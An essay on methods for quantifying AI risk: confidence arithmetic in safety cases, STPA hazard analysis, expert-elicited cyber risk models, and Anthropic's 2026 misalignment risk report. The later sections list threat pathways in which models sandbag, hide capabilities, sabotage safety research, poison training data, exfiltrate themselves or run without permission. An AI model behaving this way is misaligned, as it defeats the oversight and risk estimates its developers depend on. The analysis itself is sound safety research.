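The probability that an argument is sound measures confidence in the argument and is easily mistaken for the probability that the system is safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster.

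The claim can also contain its own probability. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety arguments, gives the example "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines" (99.9%). The remaining 5% is doubt about whether the reliability is better than 99.9%, not the chance that the system fails.

Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the yearly risk of a serious attack is 0.1%. The overall risk also depends on how high the risk is if that claim is wrong. If it is 0.2%, the overall risk is about 0.105%. If it is 20%, the overall risk is about 1.1%. Two developers could therefore report the same confidence in the same claim and face overall risks that differ by about a factor of ten.

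### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

A safety case supports its main claim with smaller claims, which rest on evidence or on further claims. One way to estimate confidence in a claim is to multiply the confidences in the claims that support it. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment's main claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five more, and taking the model offline within one day after that. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these three claims, the product is about 22%.

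Multiplying the figures is correct if each one already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. It is misleading when the claims are separate pieces of evidence for one conclusion. Suppose a developer is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident of this from an automated analysis of the code. The product is 85.5%, so the second piece of evidence appears to make the conclusion less likely. In the same way, a thorough safety case with 50 well-supported claims could score lower than a careless one with five.

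The product can also be too low because a conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. If detection takes two days instead of one but the update takes only three, the company still meets the seven-day limit. Even if it misses the limit, harm follows only if somebody uses the model for an attack in the meantime. So even if the 22% were correct, it would not mean a 78% risk of harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative was to add doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence:

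doubt in the conclusion ≤ sum of the doubts in the premises

If the premises together guarantee the conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The doubt in the conclusion is therefore at most the sum of the doubts in the premises, which is the same upper bound as for an OR gate. This bound holds however the premises depend on each other, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence. Three premises at 99% confidence guarantee at least 97% confidence in the conclusion. In the seven-day example, the doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to more than 100%, so the bound guarantees no confidence in the conclusion.

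The two methods nearly agree when confidence is high. The fragment has seven parts, including the claims that justify each step of reasoning. Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3% confidence in every part to be 95% confident in the conclusion, whichever method they used. They doubt that a developer could be that confident in claims about future events, and the fragment is only a small piece of a full safety case.

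According to SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about its software for safety arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby's research group meant the sums to help assessors keep track of weak and strong parts of an argument, not to settle overall decisions. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use. They wrote that both methods give very low confidence in the main claim and take almost no account of what the argument is. In their new method, the calculation depends on how the claims relate. The table gives their results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

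| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the ones before | Multiply 90% by the later claims' confidences given the earlier ones (89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems | Average the confidences | 85% |
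| They cover the same problems, and the strongest covers all that the others do | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| They cover the same problems by independent methods | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Doubt in the conclusion ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the judgement about how the claims relate can matter far more than the confidence in any one of them. The last row also assumes independence, but between lines of evidence rather than safeguards. Two sets of tests could both be wrong for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it was being evaluated.

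The new method also has difficulties. In the example of the unreachable code, multiplying the doubts gives 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods really are diverse, and get about 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gives 95%, and a developer who is wrong about diversity still has the test results.

### Counterexamples from NASA

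Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA. Most used networks of conditional probabilities or theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit this test.

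One counterexample starts from the original argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B and because the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor could therefore be almost certain that the list was incomplete and still get a reassuring result.

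Other counterexamples involve averaging confidence across claims. If one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although nobody has learned anything. Averaging can also hide a single very weak claim among 19 strong ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. Assessors must first check that the argument is logically sound, so they would reject a case that relied on a claim with 0.01% confidence. If they carried on anyway, the method would multiply by that figure and give about 0.009%. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that if a claim were split into ten smaller ones, each would deserve less confidence than the original. These replies deal with the extreme cases, but in practice an assessor is more likely to be moderately and wrongly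 confident that a list of pathways is complete, and no way of combining numbers will correct that. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also depends on a claim that its list of pathways suffices.

More broadly, Graydon and Holloway complained that hardly anyone had tested whether the techniques work. Most of the inventors gave one example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up its technique and to judge it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts and found that 13 expected the technique to make assessments more accurate, but this is only evidence of their opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid the known counterexamples, but that does not show that a technique works.

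### Doubts that share a cause

A defeater is a reason why a claim in a safety case might fail. The cyber template lists eight, and Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely each was to hold up under investigation by having language models act as an expert panel ten times. The estimates included 71% for cyber risks outpacing the monitoring, 67% for developers having reasons not to shut a model down, and 66% for evaluators biasing their tasks under pressure. The lowest was 19%, for models that scheme to get around their training. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the safety case would remove or reduce most of these doubts.

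If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 0.03%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 27%, because the most likely defeater has a probability of 73%. The individual estimates do not determine which figure is closer to the truth. Some overlap is likely, because commercial pressure could both bias the evaluators and discourage a shutdown. The claims in the seven-day fragment also share causes. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget and team may serve monitoring, updating and withdrawal, so one round of cuts could weaken all three.

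Each estimate varied little over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but this doesn't show that the estimates are correct, because the language models on the panel can share a mistake and repeat it in every run.

Searching for defeaters may be more useful than the numbers. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the safety team, and then outside the company, to look for flaws, because those who write a safety case are motivated to believe it. They mention a missile defence system where an outside review found a risk of accidental launch.

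Outsiders can't list attacks that nobody has invented yet, and the template relies on monitoring after release to catch those. Barrett and colleagues describe a problem with this but don't solve it. If the developer still doubts the monitoring, it should assess the risk from attacks the monitoring would miss. But these attacks are new by definition, so nobody can say how likely or harmful they are.

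### Splitting an event into stages

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, in an article that listed six stages Trump would have to survive. A chance of about 52% at each stage gives an overall chance of 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

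Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. People tend to forget this condition, and they are reluctant to use probabilities close to 100%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Readers who know that most people are overconfident might have thought the 90% was too high. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 60%, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% will get at most 11%.

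The best-known use of this method in AI safety is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
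| It is much harder to build it aligned than to build a misaligned version that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would bring it to about 12%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the estimate as much too low, and a multi-step estimate like this could be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in 2022. Neither that accusation nor the revision shows which of the six probabilities was wrong, but the separate steps let critics say where they disagree.

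*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* makes a similar case in defending a step-by-step estimate of whether frozen bodies could be revived. It argues that when there is little else to go on, listing the steps makes a forecaster think about each one and guards against overoptimism about plans.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out the opposite mistake. Someone who lists many alternative routes to an event and slightly overestimates each will get a total that is too high. Suppose a hundred independent pathways each have a true risk of 0.01%, for a total of about 1%. An analyst who won't go below 0.1% for any of them will get about 9.5%. A fault tree multiplies probabilities within pathways and adds them across pathways, so reluctance to use extreme numbers can distort the result in both directions, and the errors may not cancel.

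If an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps towards harm and sets them too low, the product is also too low and the system looks safer than it is. In a safety case the steps lead towards safety, so the same error makes the system look more dangerous than it is. One check is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly, or with fewer steps, and to investigate if the answers differ widely.

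### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, objects more fundamentally to building an estimate from parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and managers, and that many accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as specified. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the sensors and software both worked as specified, but the sensors registered a jolt when the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as the landing and shut the engines off too early.

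Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses to prevent. Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, such as a monitor ordering the hospital's AI agent to stop, they ask how it could be unsafe.

- The monitor never gives the order, because the agent's log leaves out the relevant action.
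- It gives the order while the agent is moving patient records, and half of them become unreadable.
- It gives the order too late.
- It lifts the order too soon, before staff have deleted the malicious email.

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each case and what design rule would prevent it. In the second case, the monitor detects a real problem and the agent obeys, so an analyst who looked only for failed safeguards would probably miss it. Analysts can add this event to a fault tree once they have thought of it, and STPA gives them a systematic way to find it.

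STPA produces a list of scenarios and requirements, not a probability. Nobody has data on how often a new design will cause a monitor to stop an agent at the wrong moment, and Leveson doubts that anyone can justify probabilities for design mistakes and management decisions. The list can show that an estimate left something out, but not how much risk the omission adds.

Several safety engineers want AI developers to take a similar view of the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to look for failures that come from complexity and close coupling as well as from faulty components. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a single argument that covers the model, the system around it and the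 social setting. They also acknowledge a complaint they attribute to Leveson and others, that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

Simon Mylius, one of Barrett's co-authors, applied STPA to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that might try to evade its developer's controls. He listed unsafe control actions, traced how some could arise, and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The method still depends on what the analysts put in the diagram. If they draw only one company's model and its safeguards, they will not find an attack that combines harmless answers from that model with help from another company's.

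## Numerical risk models of AI built from expert estimates

A developer can't tell from a list of unsafe scenarios whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried to supply such numbers by asking experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a method meant for several kinds of AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack in which the attackers use AI.

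### The case for putting a number on it

The researchers mainly criticize capability thresholds. A developer may add safeguards once its AI reaches a threshold, but it can't know whether they are enough unless someone has estimated the risk before and after. With an estimate of yearly damage, the developer could compare the risk with a regulator's limit or with a better-understood risk in another industry. Events could also prove the estimate wrong, whereas a forecast that AI will "significantly" help attackers is compatible with almost any outcome. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures hardly change, someone has to look for the mistake.

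Early estimates can be useful even if they are poor. The NRC stopped relying on the overall figure from its Reactor Safety Study, but the study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the huge failures regulators had focused on. Four years after the study, the accident at Three Mile Island developed from such events. Murray and colleagues publish their figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

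### Building a ransomware model

The method has six steps. In the first, the researchers choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. Their categories allow 560 combinations. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and built risk models for nine. One of these covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The attackers rank in the middle of a five-level scale from amateurs to the most capable states. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal the victim's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

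Next, the researchers split the risk into factors that an expert can estimate:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The risk model splits the probability of success further by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, such as getting initial access or moving from one computer to others on the network. The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

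The third step is to set a baseline, the value of every factor when attackers get no real help from AI. The data are thin because attackers mostly publicise their successes and victims often keep quiet, so a cybersecurity expert reviews each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. However, the other nine figures could still be wrong in ways that look plausible.

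In the fourth step, the researchers pick indicators of what an AI can do. For the cyber models they used Cybench, which contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and matched every factor to one of the two. Some of these matches are poor, since neither benchmark tests whether an AI can trick people.

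Experts then link the indicators to the factors. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI can reliably do and estimate each factor, such as how likely attackers would be to get initial access with that AI's help. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The researchers approached 43 experts for the ransomware model, and nine took part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. The experts then discussed their answers online and made all the estimates again.

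Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the yearly damage. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution. The table shows one repetition, with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 times |
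| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $81 million | 4.05 times |

The damage quadruples even though no factor rises by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates all four factors by 50% will overestimate the damage by a factor of about five.

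### What the nine experts produced

Murray and colleagues ran the ransomware model for the best AI of late 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of Cybench, while the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. The experts' answers implied higher damage than the baseline in both cases, with much more uncertainty in the second.

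The results were so skewed that the average was higher than three-quarters of them. A few very high estimates can have this effect. Suppose eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks it will multiply the damage by fifty. The average is then a 7.3-fold increase, far more than eight of the nine expect. Anyone using such an average should check how much of it comes from one person.

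The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Some also seemed unaware of how unusual their views were, because they didn't reliably give wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's. The correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, and one gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be.

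The spread of simulated results shows uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. If 10% of the results exceed $1 billion, there is a 10% chance that the long-run average is that high, but the damage in a single year could be much higher. An attack that costs $50 billion once a century adds $500 million to the yearly average, but an expert picturing a normal ransomware attack could easily leave it out. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses matter, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

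The estimates also become outdated quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, came out less than a year after the study. The estimates for the imaginary AI, which the experts were least sure of, are probably now the more relevant ones.

### What the ransomware model assumes about dependence

Multiplying average success rates for the steps of an attack could give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the five averages gives an overall rate of 8%. But skilled attackers complete all five steps 59% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true overall rate is about 30%.

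Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They argue that this implies all the earlier steps succeeded too, because a failure anywhere ends the attack. That works if the experts read the question this way. In the example, they should answer 60% for the first step, 75% for the second, 84% for the third and so on, because skilled attackers make up a growing share of those who remain. Experts who considered only the previous step would answer 75% for every step after the first, and the product would be 19% instead of 30%.

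The risk model also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. Suppose AI gives attackers either a 1% or a 5% chance of success, with equal probability, and that 10 groups attack in the first case and 50 in the second. If each group tries once, the expected number of successes is 1.3. Ignoring the link and multiplying the average number of groups (30) by the average chance of success (3%) gives 0.9. The simulation captures some of these links because each draw uses one expert's answers throughout. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

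All nine risk models estimate AI's effect from benchmark results, so if testers fail to draw out what an AI can do, or the AI hides its ability, the estimated risk will be too low in every model. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if it were added to the models. For simplicity, they also set the probability of success by an unmodelled route to zero.

The biggest omission for a developer is safeguards. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which Murray and colleagues justify on the grounds that determined people can still get round the safeguards of leading models. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains access. This would be hard to estimate, for the reasons given in earlier sections, because it depends on the safeguards' joint miss rate against people who keep trying. The risk models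 also assume that the businesses under attack don't improve their defences. The results therefore describe what might happen if every attacker in the scenario had a certain level of AI, not the risk that one company's release adds.

### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce and expensive, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate AI's effect in the other eight scenarios. They gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity experts to imitate, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

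They also tried this on the ransomware model, where they could compare the answers with the human experts'. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' answers sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model's did. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right. All five were the same language model given different descriptions, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Kohli found shared mistakes even among models from different companies.

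In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. It lowered the risk of espionage by top-level state hackers and of ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead or slow down the attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical reason. For quantities, they calculate the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

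average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline for attempts per year has a most likely value of 20 and a range of 10 to 150, giving an average of 40. To account for help from AI, the language model raises the most likely value to 25, but it also narrows the range to 15 to 35, so the average falls to 25. The estimates therefore imply that AI reduces attempts by more than a third, although the higher most likely value was meant to reflect an increase.

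The risk of loss of control, where an AI escapes its developer's oversight, is even harder to estimate from evidence. Experts have no baseline without AI to start from, so they have to estimate the failure rate of every safeguard. If four safeguards must all fail, and each fails independently 10% of the time, the risk is one in 10,000. At 30% each it is about one in 120, and at 50% it is one in 16. The result depends on which rate the experts choose, and reasonable experts could choose any of these for an AI that nobody has built yet.

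### Scanning widely and rating coarsely

SaferAI's scenarios are detailed but cover only part of one area of risk, and the researchers don't give a total risk estimate. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues instead want assessors to cover as many kinds of harm as possible and accept rougher estimates, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

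Their assessors work through a long list of an AI system's features in four categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society or nature that it could harm. They imagine each feature at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm both from things the AI does badly and from dangerous things it does well. The worst cases may combine the two, as when an agent is good at carrying out plans but poor at foreseeing their side effects. More thorough versions also examine how pairs of features interact.

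The assessors then trace the steps from the feature to the harm and choose one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The highest likelihood band covers probabilities from one in ten to one in two, and the lowest covers anything below one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of features, and its overall result is the highest level found anywhere. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average could hide the worst scenario. But the maximum doesn't add risks together, so a developer with a hundred independent pathways at 0.1% each would get the same level as a developer with only one, although the first developer's total risk is about 9.5%. A second output counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, so a careful reader could notice the hundred pathways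 and add up their risks.

When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate. Larger teams will therefore tend to report higher risk levels for the same system. Even if the card overstates each risk, it can still understate their sum.

### Asking for the total directly

A developer could skip the risk model, show cybersecurity experts a new AI and all its test results, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause each year. Those experts could consider effects that the ransomware model omits. Criminals may rush to a profitable kind of attack, and victims who lose enough money will improve their defences. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and governments may step in if the damage grows. Any one of these effects could change the expected damage more than a better estimate of one step in an attack would.

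The comparison with nuclear power is also limited because engineers have measured how often valves and pumps fail, and they learn something they could not have guessed by combining those rates. The ransomware model relies on experts' estimates of AI's effect, and the modellers could have asked those experts for the total directly. The model may even hide disagreement among them. If the experts agree on every step but not on the total, at least some of them must reject the way the modellers combined the steps.

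Splitting a broad question into smaller ones still has two advantages. Experts who answer a broad question may each imagine a different attack, which makes it unclear whether they disagree about the facts or understand the question differently. A total also doesn't show a business what to fix. In the ransomware model, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher privileges on a computer than at spreading through the network, while attackers with the AI of late 2025 failed more often at spreading. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that splitting a question forces modellers to pick particular attack routes and miss others that an expert would have allowed for in a broader answer.

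It is still unclear whether splitting a question up improves estimates of AI risk. A standard textbook on expert judgement cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as showing that splitting helps, but these are old and may not apply to AI. SaferAI's researchers would like to compare estimates made with and without splitting, but have not had the money or the experts' time. No one has checked the cyber models against real losses either. Murray and colleagues report one prediction that others could test: ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI can do all of BountyBench. Even if that happens, the rise will be hard to attribute to one level of AI, because AI and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

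Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to ask experts for both the total and the detailed estimates, with the total first so that the details don't influence it. If their direct answers centre on $200 million but their detailed answers imply $20 million, the risk model may lack an important pathway, or the experts may have committed the multiple-stage fallacy.

### What a workshop of modellers could not solve

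Jackson and colleagues, several of whom built these methods, drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They list most of the problems above as open. Most risk models treat the factors as independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five factors have ten pairs that might depend on each other, and ten factors have 45. Somebody has to guess a number for each correlation that modellers add, and the extra guesses can cancel the benefit of including it.

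More detail may also give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Participants thought many current estimates may be only lower bounds, because they include just a fraction of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first, but it can't show that the risk is below a limit, which a decision to release a model usually requires.

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI cannot be validated in the usual way, by comparing them with what happened, because the catastrophes have not happened and the estimates are meant to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI helps novice hackers. They also consider it circular to use language models as experts, because the models would be assessing the same kind of system as themselves. More capable models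 might even bias their answers strategically.

One of their proposals is to build several risk models on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of safeguards, a developer can act on the ranking. This agreement is stronger evidence when the models differ more, because two that use the same benchmarks and the same nine experts could easily share the same errors.

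According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues (who include several of the SaferAI researchers) propose requiring developers to give firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable in any circumstances, and to estimate probabilities for the rest. The FAA's ban on single failures that could cause a catastrophe is a rule of this type. For AI, guarantees are easier to give about a system's surroundings than about its behaviour. A company can make sure that an agent has no connection to a power station's controls, but it can't prove what a large language model will do with every possible input. Misuse is even harder to rule out, because developers can't control what people do with a chatbot's answers.

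## Anthropic's August 2026 risk estimate and its outside review

SaferAI's numbers describe attacks by people who have help from an AI. Anthropic has tried to estimate a different danger, that its own models might do serious damage of their own accord, and it states its estimate in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. The report has chapters on AI that automates research, on chemical and biological weapons, and on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The misalignment chapter is the most explicit of the three about how to combine the parts into an overall estimate.

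In that chapter, Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for example because it is unethical, illegal or contrary to the company's written principles for its models. Honest mistakes don't count. The chapter focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

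### Splitting the total

Anthropic starts with all the catastrophic harm it should expect from misalignment after its safeguards have done their work, and splits this into three terms:

total = harm through listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from engineered misalignment

Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI caused it on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. The first two terms cover misalignment that arises naturally. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a model could do harm:

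- It holds back effort across safety research in general.
- It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
- It plants flaws in code that would help a future misaligned model.
- It corrupts the training data of future models.
- It copies itself out of Anthropic's computers and operates on its own.
- It keeps running inside Anthropic without permission.
- It undermines research at another large AI developer.
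- It undermines decisions in a major government.

Anthropic then splits the harm through these pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to believe its models have. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it appears over a broad range of inputs and should have shown up in training or testing. Or it can be context-dependent, appearing in conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly have missed it. For each kind,

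expected harm = P(it exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

These equations are true by definition, because they only divide the harm into categories. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls them accounting identities and doubts that they are a useful way to think about the problem, since nobody can measure the quantities. Their one practical use is to show where each of Anthropic's eight main claims fits.

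| Part of the total | Does it exist? | Harm if it does | Will Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Rated together with the harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
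| Unlisted pathways | Anthropic considers its list sufficient (Claim 7) | | |
| Engineered misalignment | Low risk overall (Claim 8) | | |

The table omits Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, because it is not a rating of any one term. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on to judge and restrain its models.

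### Multiplying and adding words

Anthropic concluded from the first three rows that the risk through the listed pathways is very low, but it rated the overall risk one step higher, as low, citing greater uncertainty and recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low.

The step from the first three rows to "very low" is reasonable, because if the harm is low and Anthropic will probably prevent most of it, what remains should be lower than low. The addition is harder to follow. Mowshowitz points out that Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and that a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. So by Anthropic's own ratings, the total could not have been very low, regardless of its arguments about the listed pathways. Anthropic may have meant "low" more loosely in Claim 8 than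 in its overall rating, but that would mean using the word in two senses in the same sum.

Mowshowitz also finds no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium". Suppose "very low" means a yearly chance of catastrophe below 10 in 100,000, "low" means 10 to 100 in 100,000, and "medium" means anything higher. If unlisted pathways and engineered misalignment each contribute 60 in 100,000, both are low, but their sum of 120 is medium. If each contributes 15, both are still low, and so is their sum of 30. Rating the total therefore requires the underlying numbers, which Anthropic does not give.

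A similar problem arises within Claim 3, which Anthropic supports with four lines of evidence. Anthropic judges unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and reaches the same judgment from the alignment assessment, in which staff test and examine a model for signs of bad intentions. It judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, and again based on a review of how it trained Mythos 5 and Model 2. From all four, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

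Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of multiplying the doubts gives 20% × 35% × 35% × 20%, or about 0.5%. If they all depend on the same assumption, together they may be no stronger than the best one alone, which gives 20%. "Very unlikely" fits 0.5% much better than 20%. The four lines do share the assumption that Anthropic would notice misalignment. Anthropic takes the absence of severe misalignment in earlier models as evidence about the new ones only because it thinks it would have noticed, and the alignment assessment works only if misalignment leaves signs that staff can find.

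A precise figure could easily have been worse than a rating in words, as with the Reactor Safety Study's figure for control rods. Anthropic raised its rating because it trusted its arguments less, which is the same kind of correction as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments but doesn't require inventing two probabilities. However, readers can't tell how much doubt it takes to move the rating one step.

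### How much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic argues for Claim 1 mainly from tests in which its models did poorly at reasoning without leaving a trace and at disguising what they were doing. Many of the other claims treat a lack of observed misconduct as evidence that little occurred, so they would fail if Claim 1 were false, as Anthropic accepts.

A false Claim 1 would be what earlier sections call a common cause. The table uses invented numbers to show how it might affect the three kinds of misalignment. Each cell is the chance that the misalignment exists, times the chance that it would then lead to a catastrophe in a given year if nobody intervened, times the chance that nobody intervenes.

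| Kind of misalignment | Claim 1 is true | Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.01% × 20% = 2 in 100,000 | 100% × 0.05% × 80% = 40 in 100,000 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.5% × 1% × 40% = 2 in 100,000 | 5% × 1% × 80% = 40 in 100,000 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 10% × 0.1% × 20% = 2 in 100,000 | 50% × 0.1% × 80% = 40 in 100,000 |
| Total | 6 in 100,000 | 120 in 100,000 |

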